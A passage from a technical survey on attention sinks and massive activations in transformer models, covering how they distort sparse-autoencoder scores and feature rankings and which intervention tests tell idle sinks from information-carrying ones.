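The measure also depends on text length, so a model can appear less compressed just because the test texts are longer. In the example, increasing the number of ordinary rows from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the massive row's share from 99.99 to 99 percent. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share fell from 88 percent in texts of 128 tokens to 67 percent in texts of 512.

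For Llama, these results favor the one-token reading of the entropy. The entropy depends on more than PC1's share, so the ordinary tokens could still be mildly compressed along several directions. Sinks may also limit mixing in the middle layers, as proposed in the functional account, even if the ordinary tokens keep most of their dimensions. The success of classifiers in those layers then needs another explanation.

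*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) cites this account when choosing which layer of Evo, a model trained on DNA, to use for predicting antibiotic resistance. It uses layer 10 because extreme norms and apparent compression begin at layer 11. That choice conflicts with the original claim that such tasks work best during compression. The choice also rests on numerical stability and earlier studies of middle layers, so it may be sound even if the compression comes mostly from one token.

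### Scores of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$, called a feature, has length 1, and most of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses. They usually judge the reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.

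If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$$

Here "content" means everything outside PC1. In Qwen2.5 7B, $w_1$ is about 0.999, so an autoencoder could reconstruct only PC1 and still explain about 99.9 percent of the variance.

Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the activations of ten language models. The autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1) unexplained. Across models, the error along PC1 was negligible, so the unexplained share of the total variance was smaller than the unexplained share outside PC1 by a factor of almost exactly $1/(1-w_1)$, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total variance.

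The same thing happens in vision models. In DINOv2-base, the unexplained fraction was 1.3 percent overall and 34 percent outside PC1. In a version with registers, PC1's share of the patch variance fell from 96 to 4 percent, and the two unexplained fractions were nearly equal.

### Features that only look important

Researchers also rank an autoencoder's features by how much the model's loss increases when they set one feature to zero. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the features ranked most important were less likely than random features to reappear in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, although important features should presumably reappear. About 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They counted two features as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

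A small example shows why. Suppose a sink token has an activation of 2,600 along a direction $v$, and $u$ is any perpendicular direction. One feature along $v$ could represent it, but so could two slanted features:

$$2600\,v=1838\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2}+1838\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}$$

The components along $u$ cancel. Since $u$ is arbitrary, each training run can produce a different pair. If an analyst removes the second feature, $1300\,v+1300\,u$ remains. Normalization would undo most of the loss along $v$, but the feature looks important because removing it breaks the cancellation and leaves the token with a huge component along $u$ that the model never produced.

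In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of a feature outside PC1 caused 88 to 100 percent of the average damage from removing the whole feature.

The result depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. Many recent autoencoders use TopK, which limits the number of active features but not the size of their coefficients. In the example, the coefficients of the slanted pair add up to 3,677, while a single aligned feature needs a coefficient of only 2,600, so a penalty on the sum of coefficients favors the aligned feature. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of matching features among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. Autoencoders with the older ReLU design, which includes this penalty, scored at least 95 percent in all eight models where Delisle and Tan tested them. Findings from those autoencoders are less likely to have this problem.

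The main correction is to subtract PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterward. In every model where the most important features had matched less often than the rest, this raised the match rate among the top 50, from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Ignoring every feature noticeably aligned with PC1 worked about as well and required no retraining. In GPT-2, the average effect of removing one of the top 50 features then fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, so most of their apparent importance had come from the artifact.

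The correction also matters for steering, in which researchers change a model's behavior by editing its features. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" after a change of subject. A trial failed if an irrelevant noun also switched the preference. The table shows how often the trials succeeded.

| Model | Original ranking | PC1-aligned features ignored | PC1 removed before training |
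|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |

The rates in GPT-2 and Qwen are still low, so the artifact was not the only obstacle. In Gemma 2 2B, where massive activations dominate less, the success rate was 64 to 65 percent with every ranking.

Other results hardly changed. The share of all features that match between runs stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so massive activations do not explain the general instability of sparse autoencoders. The correction changed the performance of classifiers that used 20 selected features by less than one percentage point on average. Classifiers trained directly on activations can be more vulnerable, as Kim and colleagues' probes were.

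### How released autoencoders handle the first token

Developers of public autoencoders often exclude or rescale extreme tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from training. It also divides all activations by one constant so that the same training settings work across layers. Excluding BOS reduces the influence of massive tokens, but dividing by a constant does not, because it leaves the ratios between tokens unchanged.

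Delisle and Tan compared the content error with the total error in several releases. A ratio near 1 means the usual score is fair.

| Release | Treatment of extreme tokens | Median ratio of content error to total error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Excludes start, end and padding tokens | 1.05 |
| Llama Scope | Same | 1.02 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Same | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders | Centers and rescales every token | 1.03 |
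| Qwen Scope, tested on all tokens | Excludes extreme norms in training | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, extreme norms also removed from the test | Same | About 1.03 |

Rescaling each token explains the low ratio for OpenAI's autoencoders. The same dictionary has a ratio of 10.9 on the original activations. Gemma Scope 2 shows that excluding special tokens does not always solve the problem. The middle layer of Gemma 2 9B also has a ratio of about 1.6, well above the Gemma Scope median.

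Qwen Scope's autoencoders were trained without extreme tokens and cannot reconstruct them. At layer 7, the total error on all tokens was slightly larger than the variance of the activations, so replacing every activation with the average would have been more accurate. The release does not give the cutoff for excluding tokens, and a user who applies the autoencoder to a whole text may not realize that the first token needs separate treatment.

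To test how this mismatch affects the model's loss, Delisle and Tan trained their own autoencoders with and without extreme tokens. They then replaced the activations of all tokens with the reconstructions and measured the loss.

| Model | Loss, trained on all tokens | Loss, extreme tokens excluded | Content error on ordinary tokens, all tokens → extreme tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 | 13.6% → 13.4% |
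| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 | 22.9% → 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.04 | 3.77 | 19.8% → 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.50 | 2.87 | 27.8% → 34.3% |

For GPT-2, the increase in loss multiplies perplexity by 3.3, even though the autoencoder reconstructs ordinary tokens slightly better than before. Its poor reconstruction of a few extreme tokens probably disrupts the sinks that later layers depend on. Someone who saw only the loss might conclude that the autoencoder had missed important concepts. Leaving the extreme tokens' activations unchanged during the test would avoid this mistake.

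### Discarding sinks as noise

Removing sinks from an analysis can also hide real effects. A common way to clean an attention map is to delete the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights in each row to sum to one. This discards the sink's weight, which acts as an implicit gate on the size of each token's update. Suppose the sink's value is zero, and one token gives it 99 percent of its attention while another gives it 20 percent. After rescaling, the two tokens' rows can look identical, although the second token receives an update 80 times larger.

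The strength of an attention sink can depend on the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* compared prompts with strong and weak sinks and found that the differences were mostly in the middle and late layers. An analyst who deletes the sink before comparing two prompts may therefore remove part of the difference between them.

Filtering features by their alignment with PC1 carries a similar risk. When Delisle and Tan added the penalty on coefficients in GPT-2, the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to 1,307 per autoencoder, and 72 percent of them matched between runs, up from 3 percent. The filter works well for standard TopK autoencoders, but here it would discard many reproducible features, which are very unlikely to all be accidents of training.

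Filtering out all special tokens is even riskier in research on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson reads the refusal direction at the control tokens that end the prompt or open the assistant's turn. These tokens have no content of their own and are not necessarily sinks, but the filter would remove them along with BOS.

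## Tests that tell an idle sink from one that carries information

Analysts need to distinguish no-op sinks, which do nothing, from broadcast sinks, which carry information, so that they neither discard real updates nor count attention that has no effect. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, by Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, offers the most complete set of tests for this. It derives what each kind should look like, trains small models that need one or the other, and intervenes on both kinds in pretrained vision models.

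### What each kind of sink implies

Suppose every token in some group gives a sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output for those tokens has a length of at most $\delta$. If $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector in the head, the length of the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The other tokens get at most $\varepsilon$ of the attention, so they can cancel at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of what the sink adds to the output. If the sink gets 99 percent of the attention and the output is at most 3 percent of $V_{\max}$, the sink's value is at most about 4 percent of $V_{\max}$. So when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token and outputs almost nothing, that token's value must be near zero.

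The bound weakens quickly as the sink receives less attention. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the right-hand side is at least $V_{\max}$, so every value satisfies the bound, and a head with half its attention on a sink could have near-zero output through cancellation alone.

If the sink's value has normal size instead, the table of outputs is approximately

$$O\approx a_s v_s^\top$$

where $a_s$ is the column of attention weights on the sink. Every token gets the same vector, scaled by its own weight, and the error for each token is at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. A matrix of this form has rank one. Real outputs never have exactly rank one, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, which is the sum of all squared entries divided by the square of the largest singular value:

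$$\mathrm{sr}(O)=\frac{\lVert O\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 if 100 tokens receive the same update, and 100 if they receive perpendicular updates of equal length. If each token gets a shared vector of length 1 plus its own perpendicular vector of length 0.5, the stable rank is about 1.25, so a value near 1 does not rule out some token-specific content. The stable rank also does not measure the size of the updates. A head that adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every token has a stable rank of 1 but almost no effect, so the test must also include the value norm.

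### Two tasks with known answers

In the no-op task, a single attention head receives 32 random vectors. It must output zero for vectors on one side of a fixed plane and reproduce the others, so a head that always outputs zero fails. The trained heads developed a sink with a near-zero value. This happened whether 10 or 90 percent of the tokens required a zero output, and it happened fastest when around half did.

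The broadcast task uses two layers. The token that lies furthest along a fixed direction is the source, and every token must add a rotated copy of the source to itself. The source's position varies between inputs, so the model has to find the source and pass on its content. The sink's value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens, and the update had a stable rank of about 1.

Fesser and colleagues then intervened on the trained models. For the no-op task, they used a variant in which the first token had no task of its own. Tokens that needed no update put 99.3 percent of their attention on the first token, and the others put 1.2 percent on it. The first token's value vector, measured after the output matrix, was 1/125 as long as an ordinary one. The table gives the mean squared error on each task after each intervention.

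| Change to the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task, first layer | Broadcast task, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Sink value taken from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Ordinary value taken from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Attention to the sink blocked | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the no-op task, zeroing the sink's value is harmless because the sink adds nothing to the head's output. But blocking attention to the sink does harm that output, because idle tokens then have to mix in values from ordinary tokens.

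The broadcast columns show why zeroing a sink's value is not enough to tell whether the sink carries information. Both layers put more than 90 percent of their attention on the source, and zeroing its value does more damage in the first layer than in the second. Swapping in the source's value from another input barely matters in the first layer, but in the second it makes the model broadcast the other input's content. The error measured against the answer for that content falls from 1.914 to 0.230. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other input gives an error of 2.123. Only the second layer's sink carries the information that reaches the output, although an analyst who ranked the layers by damage from zeroing would have picked the first.

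### Both kinds in pretrained vision models

In DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks form two groups. Those in early and middle layers have value vectors less than 0.2 times the normal length, as expected of no-op sinks. Those in deeper layers have value vectors of normal length and updates with a stable rank near 1, as expected of broadcast sinks. (The paper's text describes this result for plain DINOv2-G, but the plot's caption names the version with registers.) The same two groups appear in OpenAI's large CLIP model. Sinks also occur only in certain heads. In DINOv2-L, some heads have a sink for nearly 80 percent of images, while neighboring heads never have one.

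Fesser and colleagues repeated the interventions on pretrained models and measured how much the patch vectors changed in the last layer. No-op sinks behaved as in the toy task. Zeroing the sink's value changed the vectors little, as did replacing it with the head's average sink value or the sink value from another image. Inserting an ordinary value or blocking the attention changed them far more.

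Zeroing the values of the broadcast sinks, or blocking attention to these sinks, changed the patch vectors substantially, so the sinks do contribute. But replacing a sink's value with the head's average sink value, or with a sink value from another image, changed the patch vectors much less than inserting an ordinary value did. In the tested heads, therefore, most of what these sinks broadcast is the same for every image, which makes them more like the first layer of the toy model than the second.

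A sink can send the same vector to every token without that vector depending on the input, so the word "broadcast" can be misleading if it is taken to mean that the sink sends a message. Darcet and colleagues' probes show that outlier patches contain information about the whole image, but the swap test suggests that little of it passes through the sink's value vector in these heads.

In the version of DINOv2-G with registers, the registers act as both kinds of sink and absorb most of the attention that would otherwise go to sinks on patches and CLS. Most register sinks have short value vectors, but a smaller group have value vectors of normal length and produce nearly rank-one updates. An analyst who discards registers as empty placeholders could therefore discard some of the updates that patches receive.

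### What a gate does to the two kinds

A gate lets a head contribute nothing without using a sink, so it should make no-op sinks unnecessary but not affect broadcast sinks. To test this, Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers on ImageNet for 50 epochs, with one run per design. Some of the models also had a shared pathway, which pools all tokens into one vector and adds it to every token. These models were trained with a penalty on the part of the attention update common to all tokens.

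| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Shared pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate and shared pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, but the number of broadcast sinks rose about fortyfold. The paper concludes that giving the model an explicit way to make no update shifts it toward shared updates, and that the shared pathway then takes over many of those updates.

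The counts are small compared with the 368 pairs of layer and head in which a sink could occur in each image. They also depend on how a sink is defined. Here a token counts as a sink if at least 90 percent of the tokens give it at least half their attention. It is a no-op sink if the length of its value vector is at most 0.2 times the average for the other tokens, and a broadcast sink if it is at least 0.5 times that average. If every token has to give the sink at least half its attention, the standard model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate has almost none to remove. The increase in broadcast sinks is more robust. Even if every token has to give the sink at least 90 percent of its attention, the gated model has 1.05 broadcast sinks per image and the standard model has none.

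Some of the 3.80 sinks classified as broadcast could be idle, because the rule uses only the value vector, which a gate can block afterward. Zeroing the sink values in the gated model, or measuring the update after the gate, would show whether they are, but the paper reports neither test for these models.

The model also needed the penalty to make it use the shared pathway. In a version of the broadcast task, adding the pathway alone left 91 percent of the second layer's attention on one token, and adding the penalty reduced this to 6 percent. MiniMax's pilot model similarly kept many of its old sinks when given a substitute.

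### Finding the tokens to test

Fesser and colleagues ran the full set of tests only on vision models. For language models, there is evidence only for individual steps, but it makes sense to follow the same order, from the test that takes the least work to the one that takes the most.

The first step only identifies which tokens need testing. The analyst lists the tokens with extreme norms and, separately, the tokens that receive far more attention than an even share; the two lists may differ. In models that read images and text, comparing each image token's key with the key of the text's sink finds sinks more reliably than any norm does.

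A sink's strength can vary with the input even when the sink token carries no information about that input. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) studies language models that read the nodes of a graph as tokens. In one of these models, LLaGA, the two strongest sinks are always padding tokens, which fill unused places in the input. These tokens get more attention when the graph has fewer real nodes. An analyst could therefore use that attention to help predict the number of real nodes, even though the padding tokens themselves contain no information about the graph.

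### Comparing value norms

The next check, which Kobayashi and colleagues applied to BERT, multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector after the output matrix is applied. A sink with 90 percent of the attention and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.045. A word with 2 percent of the attention and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.04, about as much, though the word is almost invisible in the attention map.

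A short value does not prove that the sink is idle, because the head's whole output may be just as small. Suppose the remaining 10 percent of attention in this head is split evenly among ten words with unrelated values of length 1. Their combined contribution has a length of about 0.032. The sink's contribution is larger, at 0.045, and if it points the other way, it can cancel or even reverse the words' contribution.

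*Contribution Weights* (2026) reports this kind of opposition in language models. The sink's short value vector tends to point away from the values of content words. Shrinking it step by step to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model steadily raised perplexity. The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress the noise from weak attention. The test shows that the small values matter in total, but it changes 29 layers at once, so a few heads with larger sink values could be responsible for much of the effect. It also does not show whether the sink opposes the content or supplies a constant that later layers depend on.

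The analyst should therefore compare the sink's contribution with the rest of the head's output. If the sink's share is small there too, the analyst can leave it out when describing what the head adds to the residual stream. If the sink's value vector has normal length, the sink can contribute, and the remaining tests determine what it contributes.

The length of a head's output vector is a better guide to whether the whole head is idle than its sink is. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for picking idle heads in 14 language models. They set the chosen heads' outputs to zero and checked the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could zero 4.6 percent of heads on average and keep accuracy within 1 percent of the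 original. With the best of the other scores for each model, they could zero 12.2 percent. In 8 of the 14 models, the best score was the length of the head's output relative to other heads in the layer.

These shares are much lower than the usual sink ratios. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46 percent of heads pass the strict sink threshold of 0.8, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 8.6 percent of heads when choosing them by first-token attention and 17.1 percent when choosing by output length. The texts and procedures differ, but we would expect such a gap if many heads are idle at most tokens and useful at a few, because removing a head for the whole text also removes its few useful updates.

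The cutoffs here are also conventions. In one OLMo-2 model, marking 15 percent of heads as idle required a first-token attention cutoff of 0.077 on one benchmark and 0.265 on another. The cutoff for relative output length varied only between 0.435 and 0.473.

### Measuring the rank of the update

If the sink's value vector has a typical norm, the stable rank of the head's update over all tokens that attend to the sink helps show whether the head is broadcasting that vector to them. A stable rank near 1 means that these tokens receive nearly the same vector, scaled by different amounts. A much higher rank means that other tokens' values still shape the output, so the head may be doing something other than broadcasting, even though its attention map shows a stripe at the sink.

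A low rank does not show whether the update is useless or carries information. In a gated model, the analyst should measure the update after the gate.

### Replacing the value

Zeroing the sink's value tests whether the model uses the sink's update, and replacing the value with an average tests whether that update needs to depend on the input. Using both tests is more informative than using either alone.

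| Effect of zeroing the value | Effect of inserting the average | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The sink is idle and adds almost nothing |
| Large | Small | The model needs the update, but nearly the same one works for every input |
| Large | Large | The update may carry information about the input |
| Small | Large | The average is a poor replacement, perhaps because it includes inputs where the token is not a sink |

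In the third case, a further test is to insert the sink's value from a chosen input and check whether the output moves toward the one that input requires, as in the broadcast task. A large change alone does not show that the sink carries information, because inserting an arbitrary vector also causes one.

The replacement value has to be the average of this sink's values over other inputs. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, also replaces sink values with a mean, but takes it over all tokens in the same input. That puts ordinary content in the sink's place. If the sink is a no-op, this should do damage, and an analyst who confused the two averages would wrongly conclude that the sink carries information.

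The averaging test is uninformative for a BOS token in a causal language model. BOS can attend only to itself, so its vector and its value in every head are the same in every text, and replacing them with their averages changes nothing. Part of the good results for mean replacement in language models was therefore guaranteed, at least where the massive activations were at BOS. The test is useful when an ordinary word comes first, or when the sink is at a later token such as a period.

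None of these replacements changes where the attention goes. To test the effect of changing it, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* lowers the sink's score before softmax by adding $\log\eta$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Because softmax rescales all the weights, the sink keeps more than $\eta$ times its original weight. With $\eta=0.1$, a sink that had 90 percent of the attention still gets $0.09/(0.09+0.10)$, or about 47 percent.

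Blocking attention to a sink can do harm even when the sink is a no-op, so the harm doesn't show that the sink carries information. Neither does a large benefit from adding a sink. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for the heads behind new abilities in the Pythia models. It copied each head's attention pattern from a later checkpoint into an earlier one and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the right answer changed. Many of the top heads were just turning into sinks, and the study had to filter them out. A new sink can probably improve a prediction just by silencing a head that was adding noise.

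### Repeating the analysis without the token

The last check can take two forms. In one, the model runs as usual, and the analyst leaves the sink out only when computing statistics such as a covariance or an average. If the conclusion changes, it depended on the sink; otherwise, the sink can't explain it. This test doesn't show what the model would do without the sink.

In the other form, the analyst removes the sink from the model's computation, and the result depends on where the freed attention goes. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* handles this well for image tokens by changing only the component of the sink token's key that lies along the key of the text's own sink, which it sets to the median of the image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the freed attention returned mainly to the text's sink, and 99 percent of the answers stayed the same. But the attention map changed a great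 deal. Before the edit, the most attended image token was never on the object in question, and afterward it was on the object in 47 percent of the images. The original map would therefore have misled anyone using it to find where the model looked, even though the model's answers hardly depended on those sinks.

The same study also includes a case where removing the sinks would be a mistake. In Gemma-4, most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so a question after a large image cannot attend to the text's sink in those layers, and a few image tokens serve as sinks instead. Their value vectors have ordinary length and dominate the attention output in those layers. The edit barely reduced the attention on these tokens, yet it changed the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions by 0.53 nats. In the four models that have strong visual sinks and use full attention in every layer, the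 change was at most 0.004 nats.

A test that removes tokens also needs a control. *When Graph Tokens Sink* compared pruning the two strongest sinks with pruning two random non-sink tokens. On some data sets, pruning the random tokens also made little difference to TEA-GLM, another graph model. In those cases, if removing a sink has no effect, that shows little about the sink, because the model may not be using any of these tokens.

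### Reducing sinks before the analysis

Instead of correcting for sinks, an analyst can train them away. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training a finished model with an on-off switch on every attention weight:

$$o_i=\sum_j z_{ij}A_{ij}v_j,\qquad z_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i^\top k_j)\big)$$

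Each switch $z_{ij}$ is 0 or 1. Training minimizes the expected number of open switches while keeping the prediction error below a set limit. The remaining attention weights do not have to sum to one, so a head can output exactly zero by closing every switch and no longer needs a sink to stay idle.

GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model kept 0.44 percent. The loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token was mostly confined to the first three of 12 layers and was close to zero from the sixth layer onward, whereas in the original it stayed high through the later layers. If attention was measured after the switches were applied, the softmax could still favor the first token. But a connection that is switched off carries none of the sink's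 value, so information can flow between tokens only through the connections that remain.

Some analyses are much easier in a sparse model. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain 90 percent of the original GPT-2's behavior on a letter-sequence copying task, but only 9 for the sparse version.

An analyst who uses the sparse version is studying a different model. Of the heads that mattered most on two standard tasks, only 40 to 50 percent were the same in both models. For individual attention connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues accept this because they want a model that is easier to understand, not an explanation of the original. Someone who has to judge a model already in use still has to test any finding from the sparse version on the original. The method suits developers who can release the sparse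 model.
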